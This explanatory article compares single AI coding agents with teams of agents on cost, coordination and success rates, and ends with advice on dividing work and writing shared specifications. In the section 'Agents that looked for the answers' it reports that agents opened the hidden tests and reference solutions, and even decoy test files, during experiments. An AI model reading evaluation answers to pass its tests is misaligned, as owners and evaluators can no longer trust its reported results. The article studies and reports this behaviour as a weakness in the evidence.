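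The figure of 71.3 has another weakness. The specification had only four parts, so four of the agents in an eight-agent team held none of it. Those four sent 62% of the messages across the eight-agent runs on this task, because they had to ask the others for everything. Some of the growth between four and eight agents therefore comes from having more agents than the specification had parts.

The sixteen-step chain avoids this problem because every agent had at least one step to write. Teams sent 21.4 messages per run with four agents, 47.0 with eight and 46.8 with sixteen. The growth stopped because the largest teams mostly used broadcasts. Messages to a named agent fell from 34.6 per run with eight agents to 12.2 with sixteen, while broadcasts rose from 12.3 to 34.0. Twelve of the twenty teams with sixteen agents used only broadcasts.

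Destefanis and Aste conclude that adding agents at this size no longer adds to the cost of messaging. This holds for messages sent, but each broadcast in a team of sixteen has fifteen readers. If every agent reads every broadcast, messages received rise from about 121 per run with eight agents to about 522 with sixteen. At the prices in the earlier example, a 500-token broadcast to fifteen other agents costs 32,500 units, which is about half the 67,500 that fifteen separate messages would cost but still grows with the team.

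Individual runs vary widely around all of these averages. Destefanis and Aste ran every team without a coordinator in two separate collections, using the same instructions and the same model. The message counts from the two collections agreed in all 27 comparisons on the chain, but differed significantly in 13 of 27 on the divided specification. In one case the averages were 31.4 and 2.0 messages per run. Bai and colleagues found that even single agents could use up to 30 times as many tokens in one run as in another on the same task. An owner who tries a team once and a single agent once therefore learns very little about which is cheaper.

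### Replacing messages with files

Requiring agents to coordinate through shared files had opposite effects on the two tasks. On the divided specification, it cut output tokens by about 25% with four agents and 42% with eight, compared with teams for which this was optional. The eight-agent reduction ranged from 36% to 49% across collections. Re-reading also fell, from about 10.5 million tokens per run to 6.6 million, so longer contexts did not offset the reduction in output.

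On the four-step chain, the same rule raised output tokens by about 17% with four agents and 10% with eight. In the sixteen-agent teams, it increased token use from 333,000 to 578,000 per run, excluding re-reads, and more than tripled the number of file reads. These teams passed all their runs with or without the rule, so the tests showed no benefit from the extra tokens.

The difference comes from how the teams behaved when they had a choice. On the divided specification, they sent many one-to-one messages, often telling several colleagues the same thing, and a file could replace those repeated messages. On the chain, each agent already read the file that the previous agent had written, so requiring files only added work. An owner can tell which case applies by running a team a few times with files optional and checking the log. If one-to-one messages dominate, mandatory files will probably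 save money.

### A coordinator in name only

In the coordinator runs, one agent's instructions included a sentence naming it the coordinator. The other agents' instructions didn't mention this, and any agent could still message any other. If the label had worked, messages should have concentrated on that agent.

Destefanis and Aste looked for connections that carried a disproportionate share of an agent's traffic. In the eight-agent teams, they found none among 1,170 connections on the divided specification and two among 1,077 on the chain.

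A coordinator might still help a team settle a disagreement, and the runs with contradictory rules were the best test of this. With four agents and files allowed, teams with a coordinator passed 8 of 10 runs and teams without one passed 12 of 20, but the difference could easily be chance. On the chain, the same arrangement with a contradiction passed only 1 of 10 runs, one of the worst results in the experiment. Passing is only a rough measure of how well a team settles disputes, because a team could settle one cleanly and still fail by choosing the rule that the tests rejected.

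We can conclude little about lead agents in general from this result, because Destefanis and Aste tested whether a job title alone gives an agent a position in the team structure that the others can't ignore. In their teams it did not. A lead agent that assigns the work and receives the reports does have such a position, and the planted errors that Xie and colleagues traced from lead agents to entire teams spread through that kind of position.

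### The invoices that nobody rounded correctly

The clearest failure in the experiment came in a chain of eight steps that produces invoices. Teams of two and teams of four agents each passed nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, in which each agent handled one step, failed all ten.

All ten failures concerned rounding. A program can round each amount as it goes or round once at the end, and the results can differ by a cent. If an invoice has three items with €1.334 of tax each, rounding each item first gives €3.99, while rounding the sum gives €4.00. The tests required exact matches, so a one-cent difference caused a failure.

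The specification did settle when to round. It required the agent handling step seven to calculate the tax and pass it on unrounded, and the agent handling step eight to format the invoice and round every figure once at the end. In the smaller teams, one agent handled both steps and had both instructions in its context. In the eight-agent teams, each instruction went to a different agent, and neither was responsible for making the steps fit together.

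In the web shop, the planner had left the unit out of the specification. Here the information was complete, but dividing the work separated two halves of one rule. Each agent's step was correct, and the finished program ran without an error message.

More communication didn't help. The transcripts show that the agents discussed rounding in all ten failed runs, and the eight-agent teams sent more messages than the four-agent teams that passed, so a high message count is not evidence that the agents have agreed on anything. Across the whole experiment, teams that sent more messages tended to fail more often, perhaps because teams in trouble need to talk more. This and similar patterns explained only about a tenth of the variation.

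Destefanis and Aste needed the specification and the transcripts to find the rounding error, because the network alone would not have revealed it. The network does show where one agent's work meets another's, so an owner can go through those points before the run and ask which agent has the complete rule for each.

### Agents that looked for the answers

The agents could cheat, which is a serious objection to these results. In the main collection, the tests and a reference solution were in folders next to the agents' own, and nothing blocked access to them. Agents opened the tests in 234 runs and the reference solution in 77. The agents had not been told to open these files or to avoid them.

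Destefanis and Aste therefore did 244 more runs in which they moved the real files elsewhere and replaced them with decoys, which had the same names but no useful content. They logged every attempt to open a decoy. In 80% of these sealed runs, an agent opened the decoy that replaced the tests. The logs show no agent reading a real file, although an agent could have read one with a shell command without being logged.

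In the sealed runs, eight agents worked on the divided specification, and most of these runs had contradictory rules. The coordinator again made no reliable difference. Mandatory files again replaced most messages, which fell from 134 per run to 26 when the rules contradicted each other and from 119 to 21 when they didn't. Cheating probably doesn't explain the 42% token saving in the main collection, because the saving was larger (46%) in runs where no agent read files outside the team's folder.

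The success rates are less reliable. With contradictory rules, eight-agent teams without a coordinator passed 56 of 60 runs (93%) in the main collection but only 69 of 91 (76%) in the sealed one. Teams with a coordinator stayed about level, at 77% and 74%. When files were forbidden, teams without a coordinator had seemed significantly better in the main collection (20 of 20 against 6 of 10), but that advantage disappeared in the sealed runs.

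Other success rates from the main collection have not been checked this way. Eight-agent teams passed all ten runs on the divided specification without contradictions, but most of their file reads were outside their own folder, including reads of the tests and the reference solution. The sealed runs did not cover four-agent teams or any of the chains. The smaller teams' nine passes out of ten on the invoice chain are therefore somewhat uncertain. The ten failures are much less uncertain, because access to the answers would have made it easier to pass.

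## Deciding between one agent and several

A team's extra messages and mistakes matter to an owner only if one agent would have done the same job better or for less. Published comparisons give conflicting results. In one experiment on GitHub issues from the SWE-bench family, teams fixed 3% and 10% of the issues, while most single agents fixed about half. In another experiment on issues from the same family, a team beat single agents. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what each experiment held equal between teams and single agents.

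### What a fair comparison holds equal

Comparing a team with a single agent shows the effect of teamwork only if both have the same model, tools, information and number of tokens. If the web shop's team can run its code and the single agent can't, a win for the team shows the value of running code. If the owner explains the tax rules only to the team's planner, the single agent loses because it wasn't told the rules.

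Tokens are the hardest to equalise, because teams use more of them by design. Suppose a single agent fixes 40% of the shop's bugs, and a team that uses three times as many tokens fixes 60%. The owner could spend the same tokens on three separate attempts by the single agent and keep one that passes the tests. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed for 1 − 0.6³ = 78% of the bugs. But attempts by the same model share mistakes. Suppose instead that the agent can't fix 30% of the bugs, and that each attempt has a four in seven chance of fixing any of the others, which also averages 40%. Three attempts would then fix 64%, still more than the team. Both figures assume that the tests accurately identify correct fixes.

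*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with multi-agent teams on questions that require combining several facts. Both had the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. *PACE* (2026) breaks the results down by budget. At 100 thinking tokens, a team whose agents debated the answer led by 7.7 percentage points, but that budget cut off the reasoning of both the team and the single agent partway. The single agent led by 1.2 points at 500 tokens and by 2.3 to 3.5 points between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens.

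Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If one agent writes a message using only its own context, the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context did. A second agent that works from the message therefore has at most as much information as the first, and usually less. The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't. The theory therefore also predicts that teams will become competitive when a single agent uses its context badly. The Decoder describes such experiments, in which structured teams beat the single agent once the input text was heavily corrupted, and teams gained more when they ran on weaker models. None of these tasks involved code or tools, so the exact figures don't apply to software.

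Tran and Kiela found that the token budget controls in some commercial models, particularly Gemini 2.5, can make a team's advantage over a single agent look larger than it is. It is therefore better to compare the two by the tokens the provider bills than by the limits set beforehand.

### Seven frameworks on one model

*A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared seven frameworks, which are ready-made packages of agent loops, tools and roles. All seven ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with a limit of 100 steps per task, but the study did not give them the same tools or number of tokens. The tasks were to build programs from 1,200 short descriptions, find known vulnerabilities in 115 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), and repair 300 issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench.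 The quality score for the programs multiplies three measures between 0 and 1: how complete the code is, whether it runs, and how closely it matches the description.

| Framework | Listed as multi-agent | Program quality | Vulnerabilities found | Issues repaired | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOrchestra | Yes | 0.36 | 44% | 3% | $370 |
| OWL | Yes | 0.36 | 57% | 10% | $25 |
| OpenHands | No | 0.47 | 59% | 49% | $115 |
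| SWE-agent | No | 0.39 | 76% | 53% | $73 |
| TRAE | No | 0.40 | 62% | 51% | $66 |
| GPTswarm | No | 0.45 | 77% | 5% | $16 |
| SE-Agent, first round | No | 0.46 | 72% | 47% | $71 |
| SE-Agent, third round | No | 0.15 | 73% | 54% | $208 (all rounds) |

AgentOrchestra has a planner that directs up to three specialist agents. It produced the most complete programs of any system compared, scoring 0.86 for completeness against 0.60 for OpenHands. But its programs often failed to start, and it scored only 0.55 for running, where OpenHands scored 1.00.

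The planner used about two thirds of AgentOrchestra's tokens on every task (67%, 66% and 66%). Yin and colleagues conclude that the specialists' reports push the planner's context past the model's limit, so it loses information and makes worse decisions. They also say that agents pass on errors that the next agent doesn't notice, and cite as evidence that corrections made up 42% to 45% of AgentOrchestra's steps.

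The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because nobody varied how much the planner had to read. The other team, OWL, doesn't fit the explanation well. One of its two agents used 94% of the tokens during repair, yet corrections made up under 2% of its steps. Yin and colleagues take OWL's few corrections as a failure to notice mistakes and AgentOrchestra's many corrections as a sign of trouble, but if both patterns count as support, neither is strong evidence. They also write that teams needed nearly twice as many steps for repair, but their own figures show fewer steps for the two teams (47 and 65) than for SWE-agent, OpenHands and TRAE (67 to 78).

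The repair results are the weakest evidence about teamwork, although the gap looks largest there. AgentOrchestra, OWL and GPTswarm lacked a tool for producing patches in the required format, and they failed largely because their patches were malformed. GPTswarm, which counts as a single agent here, repaired only 5% of the issues. The differences in repair therefore mostly reflect whether a framework had a patch tool. This supports Yin and colleagues' advice to add a specialised tool before adding a specialised agent.

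How systems are grouped also affects the result. Yin and colleagues list SE-Agent as a single agent, but it is a small team by the definition used here, because one agent does the work and a summarising agent then reviews the record and writes lessons for the next round. If SE-Agent were counted as a team, a team would have the best repair score, 54%. The summaries raised its repair score by about six percentage points over three rounds, while the quality of its programs fell from 0.46 to 0.15.

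The remaining evidence compares two systems that are clearly teams, AgentOrchestra and OWL, with a few others on one model. On the two tasks that required no patches, the teams still scored lowest, although OWL found almost as many vulnerabilities as OpenHands. The costs don't show that teams are generally more or less expensive, since AgentOrchestra was the most expensive framework and OWL the second cheapest.

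### Holding prompts and tools equal

In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues kept the prompts and tools the same and changed only the model and the team structure. They tested 260 configurations, each combining a model, a structure and one of six benchmarks. The preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describes the set-up in detail.

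They compared a single agent with four team structures. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has a lead agent and three subagents. In a decentralised team, three equal agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team is a centralised team whose subagents also message each other. The table shows average success rates on the two software benchmarks and on the two benchmarks where teams made the largest difference. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs, such as configuring a server, that are done by typing commands.

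| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34% | 35% | 28% | 32% | 29% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% | 60% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

On SWE-bench Verified, nine models each tried 20 issues with every structure, for 180 attempts per structure. Single agents succeeded 94 times, hybrid teams 92 times and independent teams 80 times. The gap of two between single agents and hybrid teams is negligible, so the best teams did about as well as single agents.

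Working in teams had opposite effects on weak and strong models, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 nano, a small model, solved 5% of the issues alone and 25% to 35% in teams. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% alone and 30% to 55% in teams. Each score is based on only 20 issues, so its margin of error is about 20 points either way, but all four team structures raised GPT-5 nano's score and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's.

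The finance and Minecraft results show why the kind of task matters. To analyse a merger, one agent can read the company's official filings while another reads the news and a third assesses the effect on operations, because none of them needs the others' results to begin. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a player looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the item, in that order. The centralised teams split this among an agent that researched the recipe, one that checked the inventory and one that crafted. Only the third had real work to do, and the messages used up the budget.

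### Overhead, error amplification and the budget

The study's overheads of 58% to 515% measure extra turns. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and a hybrid team took 44.3. If total tokens are fixed, more turns leave fewer tokens for each turn. Kim and colleagues conclude that agents have too few tokens left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents.

Kim and colleagues measure error amplification in two ways. The first is a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's. On SWE-bench Verified, this is 1.16 for independent teams and 1.03 for centralised ones. The second is an estimate, based on the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. This is 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, but the 17.2 doesn't mean that independent teams fail seventeen times as often. The second measure also has only one value per team structure for all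 six benchmarks, so there is no separate figure for software.

Independent teams did badly because they had no step for comparing the agents' answers. In structures where a lead or a peer checked the work, factual errors fell by 22.7% on average. The poor result for independent teams doesn't apply to a system that runs several attempts, tests them and keeps the best, as TRAE did in the leaderboard entry that Martinez and Franch describe.

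The budgets were less equal than the study's description suggests. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of steps and the reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per trial. But the settings allow a single agent 10 steps and a centralised team up to 45 (three subagents, three steps each, five rounds). Centralised teams also had almost the same success rate as single agents but only a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens, which implies that they used about three times as many tokens. If so, the software result is even worse for teams, since they failed to beat single agents despite using more tokens. Some of the gain in finance may also come from the extra tokens rather than from teamwork.

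### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 weighted terms, including the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's success rate on the task, and the measures of overhead and error. On configurations not used in the fitting, the formula explained 37% of the variation in success rates, or 41% with a different measure of ability. A simpler version that used only ability and the number of tools and agents explained 36%, so measuring coordination added little.

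The formula was more useful for choosing between structures. It correctly predicted the best one for 87% of the held-back configurations, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the data used to fit the formula included the same benchmarks with other models. For three newer models doing web research, it predicted every time that the hybrid structure would be best, but it never was.

The study's best-known result is a threshold. If all other terms stay fixed, the formula makes the benefit of adding agents proportional to

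0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The benefit reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, extra agents should help, and above it they should hurt.

The crossing point could be well above or below 45%, because the 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. The 0.236 is also not statistically significant under a stricter test. When Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities among results from the same benchmark, a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 10% of the time. The weight that did pass the test describes a different pattern, in which every structure scores higher on tasks where single agents score higher.

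Kim and colleagues report that the 45% threshold predicted the effect of using a team in 94% of software cases. The individual scores give the same figure if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team structures beats the single agent. That makes the prediction easy to meet below the threshold, because the highest of four noisy scores will often beat a fifth by luck. In three of the nine cases below 45%, the best team solved just one more task out of 20 than the single agent. The evidence is stronger at or above 45%, where even the best of the four teams failed to beat the single agent in eight of nine cases.

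Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal law. Whether a team helps also depends on the task. Single agents scored above 45% both in Minecraft and in an office-work benchmark. In Minecraft, every team did much worse than the single agent, but at office work, decentralised teams did slightly better (66% against 63%).

### Stronger models gain less

In *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by repeating older experiments with a newer model. With ChatGPT, MetaGPT's team of agents had solved 87.7% of the HumanEval problems, against 67.0% for a single agent. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the team solved 93.2% and the single agent 90.2%. On a second set of short programming problems, another agent team's lead over a single agent shrank from 16 points to 1.2.

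A smaller lead is partly unavoidable, because a single agent that scores 90% leaves only ten points to gain. But MetaGPT's team of agents also removed a smaller share of the single agent's failures. The share fell from 63% with the old model to 31% with the new one on HumanEval, and from 33% to 6% on the second set. The older scores come from the original papers, so some of the change may reflect differences in set-up.

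The teams still used 4 to 15 times as many input tokens as a single agent on the five coding benchmarks, and 2 to 9 times as many output tokens. On about 80% of all examples, including mathematics and other tasks, the team and the single agent either both succeeded or both failed.

Gao and colleagues trace the teams' failures to three kinds of defect. First, one agent usually has to do the hardest part of the job, and giving the easier parts to other agents doesn't help it. Second, an agent can get too much input from the others. In one coding team, an analyst and a tester sent the coder so many unnecessary special cases that it failed a task the single agent could do. Third, information can get lost as the team works. In a mathematics team, one agent found the right answer, but the summary for the next round left it out, and the same agent then argued for a wrong one.

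The exception was AIME, the hardest mathematics benchmark they tried, on which teams consistently beat single agents but used 220 times as many input tokens. Difficult work may therefore still justify a team when easier work no longer does, which fits the threshold.

### Teams that beat a single agent on software

Two results run against the general pattern. One is from *BOAD* (2025), in which Xu, Zeng and colleagues used a search to choose the subagents. They think earlier teams of agents for repairing GitHub issues gained little because people designed them, and a division of work that seems logical to a person may not suit a language model.

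A model first proposes candidates, such as a subagent that finds the relevant file or one that checks a fix. In each round, the search selects a few of them, creates a lead agent to direct them and tries the team on sample issues. A model then reads the record and judges how much each subagent helped. This keeps a useless subagent from getting credit for its colleagues' success. To decide which candidates to try next, the search gives each one a priority:

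priority = average helpfulness so far + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the round number and n is how many times the search has tried that candidate. The second term favors candidates with few trials. In round 20, a subagent with an average of 0.6 over ten trials has a priority of 1.37, while one with an average of 0.4 over two trials has a priority of 2.13. The search tries the second one because two trials are too few to reject it. It occasionally adds a newly invented subagent, so it isn't limited to the initial list.

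On SWE-bench Verified, the resulting teams outperformed both single agents and hand-designed teams. On SWE-bench-Live, which uses more recent issues, a team using a 36-billion-parameter model ranked second on the leaderboard at the time, ahead of systems that used GPT-4 and Claude. Xu and colleagues attribute these results to the shorter contexts. A subagent that edits a line needs to know which line to change, but not how another agent found it.

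This doesn't show that teams are better in general, since the hand-designed teams lost to the learned ones in the same experiments. A leaderboard also compares whole systems with different models and tools, so the second-place result is weaker evidence than the direct comparison on SWE-bench Verified. The search requires many trial runs before the first real job. An owner who wants to copy the method should account for those runs, and should tune a single agent's instructions just as much before comparing the two.

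The other result comes from OpenAI's ultra mode, in which the model uses subagents. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists OpenAI's own figures from June 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 without ultra mode and 91.9 with it. Subagents therefore removed about 28% of the remaining failures, although by the 45% rule a model this strong should have gained nothing.

The two scores may not contradict the rule, because it applies to equal budgets and R&D World's comparison doesn't give token costs. Ultra mode may just make more attempts, which a single agent could also do. The gap is also small compared with the effect of the test set-up. GPT-5.5 scored 88.0 in OpenAI's tests but about 81 to 83 with a different harness. However, both Sol scores come from OpenAI, so the set-up may not explain the gap between them. An owner who cares more about the last few percent than about cost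 has a reason to try such a mode.

### The argument between Cognition and Anthropic

Companies that build agents had already argued about this in 2025. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published a post titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. It mainly argued that every action involves unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's full history make conflicting ones. The choice between cents and euros in the web shop is one such decision.

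Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* (June 2025) seemed to take the opposite side. It describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search for information in parallel. According to a summary of the post, *Multi-Agent Systems Scale Research via Parallel Agents*, this team beat a single agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests. One task, listing the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, was easy to split by company. The programmer Simon Willison had thought that one good prompt usually made several agents unnecessary, but he wrote that the post had convinced him (Willison, 2025).

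Anthropic's own figures suggest that much of the gain came from using more tokens. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool* reports that single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and teams about 15 times as many. A team thus used almost 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic also found that moving its subagents to a newer model gave a larger improvement than doubling the old model's token budget.

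Anthropic and Cognition largely agreed about software. Anthropic wrote that teams of agents suit work that splits into parallel parts or exceeds a single context, and that most coding tasks have fewer such parts than research does. It also advised against teams where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, which was Cognition's objection too. Willison had noticed that Claude Code already gave subagents some research jobs within coding tasks. An agent that only reads the code and reports back can't make changes that conflict with someone else's.

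Products have since gone beyond this advice. By 2026, Claude Code could run the teams of up to sixteen coding agents that Destefanis and Aste tested, and OpenAI was selling its ultra mode. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* still supports the warning about shared code, reporting that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs.

### A procedure for choosing

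The evidence supports starting with one agent and moving to a team only if tests on the owner's own tasks show that a team is worthwhile. The checks below start with those that take the least effort.

1. **Measure one agent.** The owner collects typical jobs with reliable tests, runs a single agent on them and records how often it succeeds and what it costs. Twenty jobs give a success rate with a margin of about 20 points either way, and a hundred jobs reduce that to about 10.

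2. **Fix the obvious causes of failure.** A missing tool can look like a lack of teamwork, as the malformed patches did. Clearer instructions, a newer model or permission to run the tests may solve the problem for less than a team would cost.

3. **Check how the parts depend on each other.** For each pair of parts, the owner asks whether an agent could finish one without knowing a decision made while writing the other. The shop's basket and checkout fail this check, because both depend on what "total" means, so one agent should write both. Translating the product pages into five languages passes it, and so does searching the code for every place that calculates tax.

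4. **Compare the success rate with the threshold.** If the parts are independent and one agent succeeds less than about half the time, a team of three or four with a lead agent that checks the work is worth a trial. If one agent already succeeds more often than that, the owner should expect no improvement in quality unless the team also gets a larger budget. If the parts depend on each other, a low success rate is not a reason to add agents.

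5. **Give both sides the same money.** If a team run costs as much as three single-agent runs, the team has to beat the best of three attempts by one agent, chosen by the same tests. Saving money with weaker models can backfire. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models in centralised teams for web research, the teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model.

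The last step is to decide whether any remaining advantage is worth the extra cost. Suppose one agent costs $2 per job and succeeds 60% of the time, while a team costs $6 and succeeds 75% of the time. The team costs $4 more and adds 0.15 successes per job, so each extra success costs 4 / 0.15, or about $27. That is too much to fix a wrong color on a product page, but it may be cheap for a bug that overcharges customers. But if giving the single agent three attempts also costs $6 and raises its success rate to 80%, the team is the worse choice however much a success is worth.

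The owner can also use both. Gao and colleagues built systems that pass requests between a single agent and a team, and report accuracy gains of 1.1% to 12% with costs up to 20% lower. In the example, running the single agent first and sending only its failures to the team would cost 2 + 0.4 × 6 = $4.40 per job instead of $6. This requires a reliable way to detect failures. The models that Cuadron and Gupta asked to judge finished code were right about half the time, so the owner should use tests rather than the agent's own assessment to decide when to call in the team.

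A new model can reverse the result, as the shrinking leads of agent teams on HumanEval show. An owner who keeps the test jobs can repeat the comparison in an afternoon and may find that a team built for last year's model is no longer worth its cost.

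## Dividing the work and writing the shared specification

An owner who decides to try a team must choose which agent writes which part and tell each agent what it needs to know about the other parts. These decisions affect each other because wherever two agents' parts meet, the specification has to settle what the agents must agree on.

### Feature, layer or stage

People usually divide software work by feature, by technical layer or by stage. In a division by feature, one agent builds everything a customer needs for one purpose, such as the web shop's checkout page, the server code behind it and the storage for orders. In a division by technical layer, one agent writes all the pages that customers see (the frontend), and another writes all the server code and storage (the backend). In a division by stage, also called a pipeline, one agent designs the whole shop, another codes it and another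 tests it. The four-agent team from the earlier examples separates planning, coding and testing by stage but divides the coding by feature.

Dividing by feature keeps the whole checkout in one context, but the basket and the checkout still have to use the same definition of "total", and both need the customer's login. Dividing by layer puts a boundary inside every feature. If a discount code has no effect, the frontend and backend coders can each suspect the other's code, and neither is responsible for making discounts work from start to finish. Dividing by stage lets one coder write the entire program, but that coder depends on the designer's documents.

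The owner therefore has to make someone responsible for each boundary as well as for each part. Nobody had that job in the invoice runs that Destefanis and Aste saw fail.

*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a system with five stages and justifies the design by citing the advantages of small tasks, short contexts and parallel work. Dividing the work by feature would offer the same advantages.

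*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) offers a principle for choosing the boundaries. It compares two ways of dividing the same program. The conventional way makes each processing step a separate part. Parnas preferred to give each part a design decision that might change, and to hide that decision from the other parts. In the shop, one part would contain the rules for calculating and rounding money, and every other part would get finished amounts from it. A change to the rounding rule would then affect only one agent's code.

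Owners can also give each agent its own files. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces instructions for a lead agent to do this when it delegates coding. Separate files prevent merge conflicts, but the agents can still disagree about an interface.

### Ten ways to organise a team

*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared these divisions and several others. Its benchmark, MSEval, contains ten web projects from a university software course, including an online shop, a messaging app and a live classroom. Teams, usually of four agents, built each project from a requirements document. Ten sets of rules determined who owned which code, who worked when and who settled disputes.

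Each team had up to three rounds. After each round, an automated grader used the running website, called its server and read its code. It then gave the team a score out of 100 and a list of unmet requirements, which the team could use in the next round. Three models, DeepSeek v4 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and GLM-5.2, were each tested on every combination of project and rules. The table shows their average best score for each of the three basic divisions. The stages were design, backend, frontend and testing, so dividing the work by stage also separated the layers.

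| Project | By feature | By layer | By stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shop | 92.7 | 85.8 | 96.2 |
| Company equipment records | 82.4 | 57.2 | 83.0 |
| User permissions | 94.1 | 96.3 | 96.0 |
| Photo restoration | 76.7 | 62.6 | 58.7 |
| Live classroom | 75.1 | 64.5 | 72.9 |
| Average of all ten projects | 82.5 | 76.9 | 81.9 |

Dividing the work by layer gave the worst results on average but the best on the permissions project, where the settings pages and the server that answers permission requests had a clear boundary. It did badly on the equipment records, where lending out one item means updating the stored record, keeping companies' data separate and writing a log entry. Small differences in the table mean little, because Ren and colleagues routinely repeated runs only for the messaging app.

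On that app, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 89.9 as a pipeline and 43.0 under open-source-style review, in which contributors propose changes and a reviewer must approve them. Ren and colleagues conclude that the organisation of a team can matter as much as the model. But they also tested two stronger models on the messaging app, and for those the same choice made little difference:

| Best score on the messaging app | Pipeline | With a manager | Open-source-style review |
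|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 94 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 86 | 90 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 90 | 81 | 43 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 83 | 89 | 73 |
| GLM-5.2 | 78 | 82 | 70 |

Ren and colleagues' data don't support their other claims, that heavy management harms performance and that pipelines give the highest quality and finish fastest. In the managed teams, an agent that wrote no code planned the work and had to approve each round. These teams averaged 81.6 over the ten projects, almost the same as the pipelines' 81.9, and had the highest average of all ten arrangements on two projects. On the messaging app, DeepSeek v4 Flash had its best result with a manager, and GPT-5.5 had its worst.

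Two other arrangements beat the pipelines, each averaging 83.3. In one, a tester wrote the acceptance tests before anyone wrote code, and in the other the agents swapped roles every round. Pipelines were also the slowest arrangement for DeepSeek v4 Pro. Cost is a better argument against managers, at least for some models. With Claude Opus 4.8, the managed team cost $834 on the messaging app, compared with $214 for the pipeline.

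### When one broken part disables the rest

Ren and colleagues sorted 1,440 failed checks by cause. More than half involved missing features or incomplete logic, such as a function that worked in the normal case but skipped a required check. Another 11% failed because something they depended on was broken. If customers can't log in to the web shop, for example, the grader can't test their order history, even if the code for it is correct. Such failures appeared in 39% of runs, and in one run a single broken prerequisite disabled 14 later checks.

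A single agent that broke the login would fail the same checks, although Ren and colleagues call this a failure specific to teams because one agent's mistake wipes out another's correct work. MSEval has no single-agent runs, so it can't show whether the problem is worse for teams, or whether any of the ten arrangements beats one agent. Either way, it makes sense to finish and test the login before other agents build on it.

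The scores also depend on unusually good feedback. In 94.7% of runs, the third round scored higher than the first, but the teams had a list of failures from the same grader that produced the scores. An owner without such a grader should expect less improvement.

### Grouping code that belongs together

Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Parallelism Pays Off*, did include a single agent, and they chose the division by measuring how strongly files depend on each other. They look for the grouping with the lowest value of

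T = W + α × C

Here W is the time taken by the longest chain of work that must be done in order. C is the total strength of the dependencies between files that belong to different agents, and α is the weight given to those dependencies. C is zero when one agent writes everything, but W is then large, and giving each file its own agent reduces W while increasing C.

In Co-Coder, a model first lists the planned files, the functions each will define and the other files each will use. The system then groups files that are strongly connected, meaning that one uses many names the other defines, and gives each group to one agent. Files that nearly all the others use, such as shared settings, get their own agents instead, and files that tie the whole program together go to one integration agent. Work on a file begins as soon as the files it needs are ready. In the web shop, the basket and discount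 code would probably share an agent, while the code that resizes product photos could go to another.

On 18 projects based on real Python libraries, a single agent running GPT-5 mini passed an average of 20.1% of the tests. A team with one agent per file passed 23.3% and cost 60% more. Co-Coder, which gives each agent a group of interdependent files, passed 34.1%, cost 35% less than the single agent and took about half the time. All three systems started from the same list of files. Grouping may not explain the whole gain over the one-agent-per-file team, because that team also lacked Co-Coder's scheduling. The gain may also be smaller with stronger models, because GPT-5 mini is a small model and weaker models tend to gain more from teams. Co-Coder can't help if nearly every file depends on nearly every other, because it puts them all in one group and a single agent does all the work.

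### One interface written out in full

Even a good division leaves some boundaries, and the specification has to describe each of them. The one between the web shop's basket and checkout could look like this:

| Item | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Owner | The basket coder. No other agent may change this interface. |
| Users | The checkout coder and the tester. |
| Call | `basket_total(basket_id, discount_code)`. The code may be empty. |
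| Result | `amount_cents`: a whole number, the price of the goods in euro cents, after any discount and including tax. `tax_cents`: a whole number, the tax contained in `amount_cents`. |
| Calculation | Add the prices, which include tax. Subtract the discount from the sum. Round once, to the nearest cent, with half a cent going up. Tax is one sixth of the rounded amount (a 20% rate), rounded the same way. |
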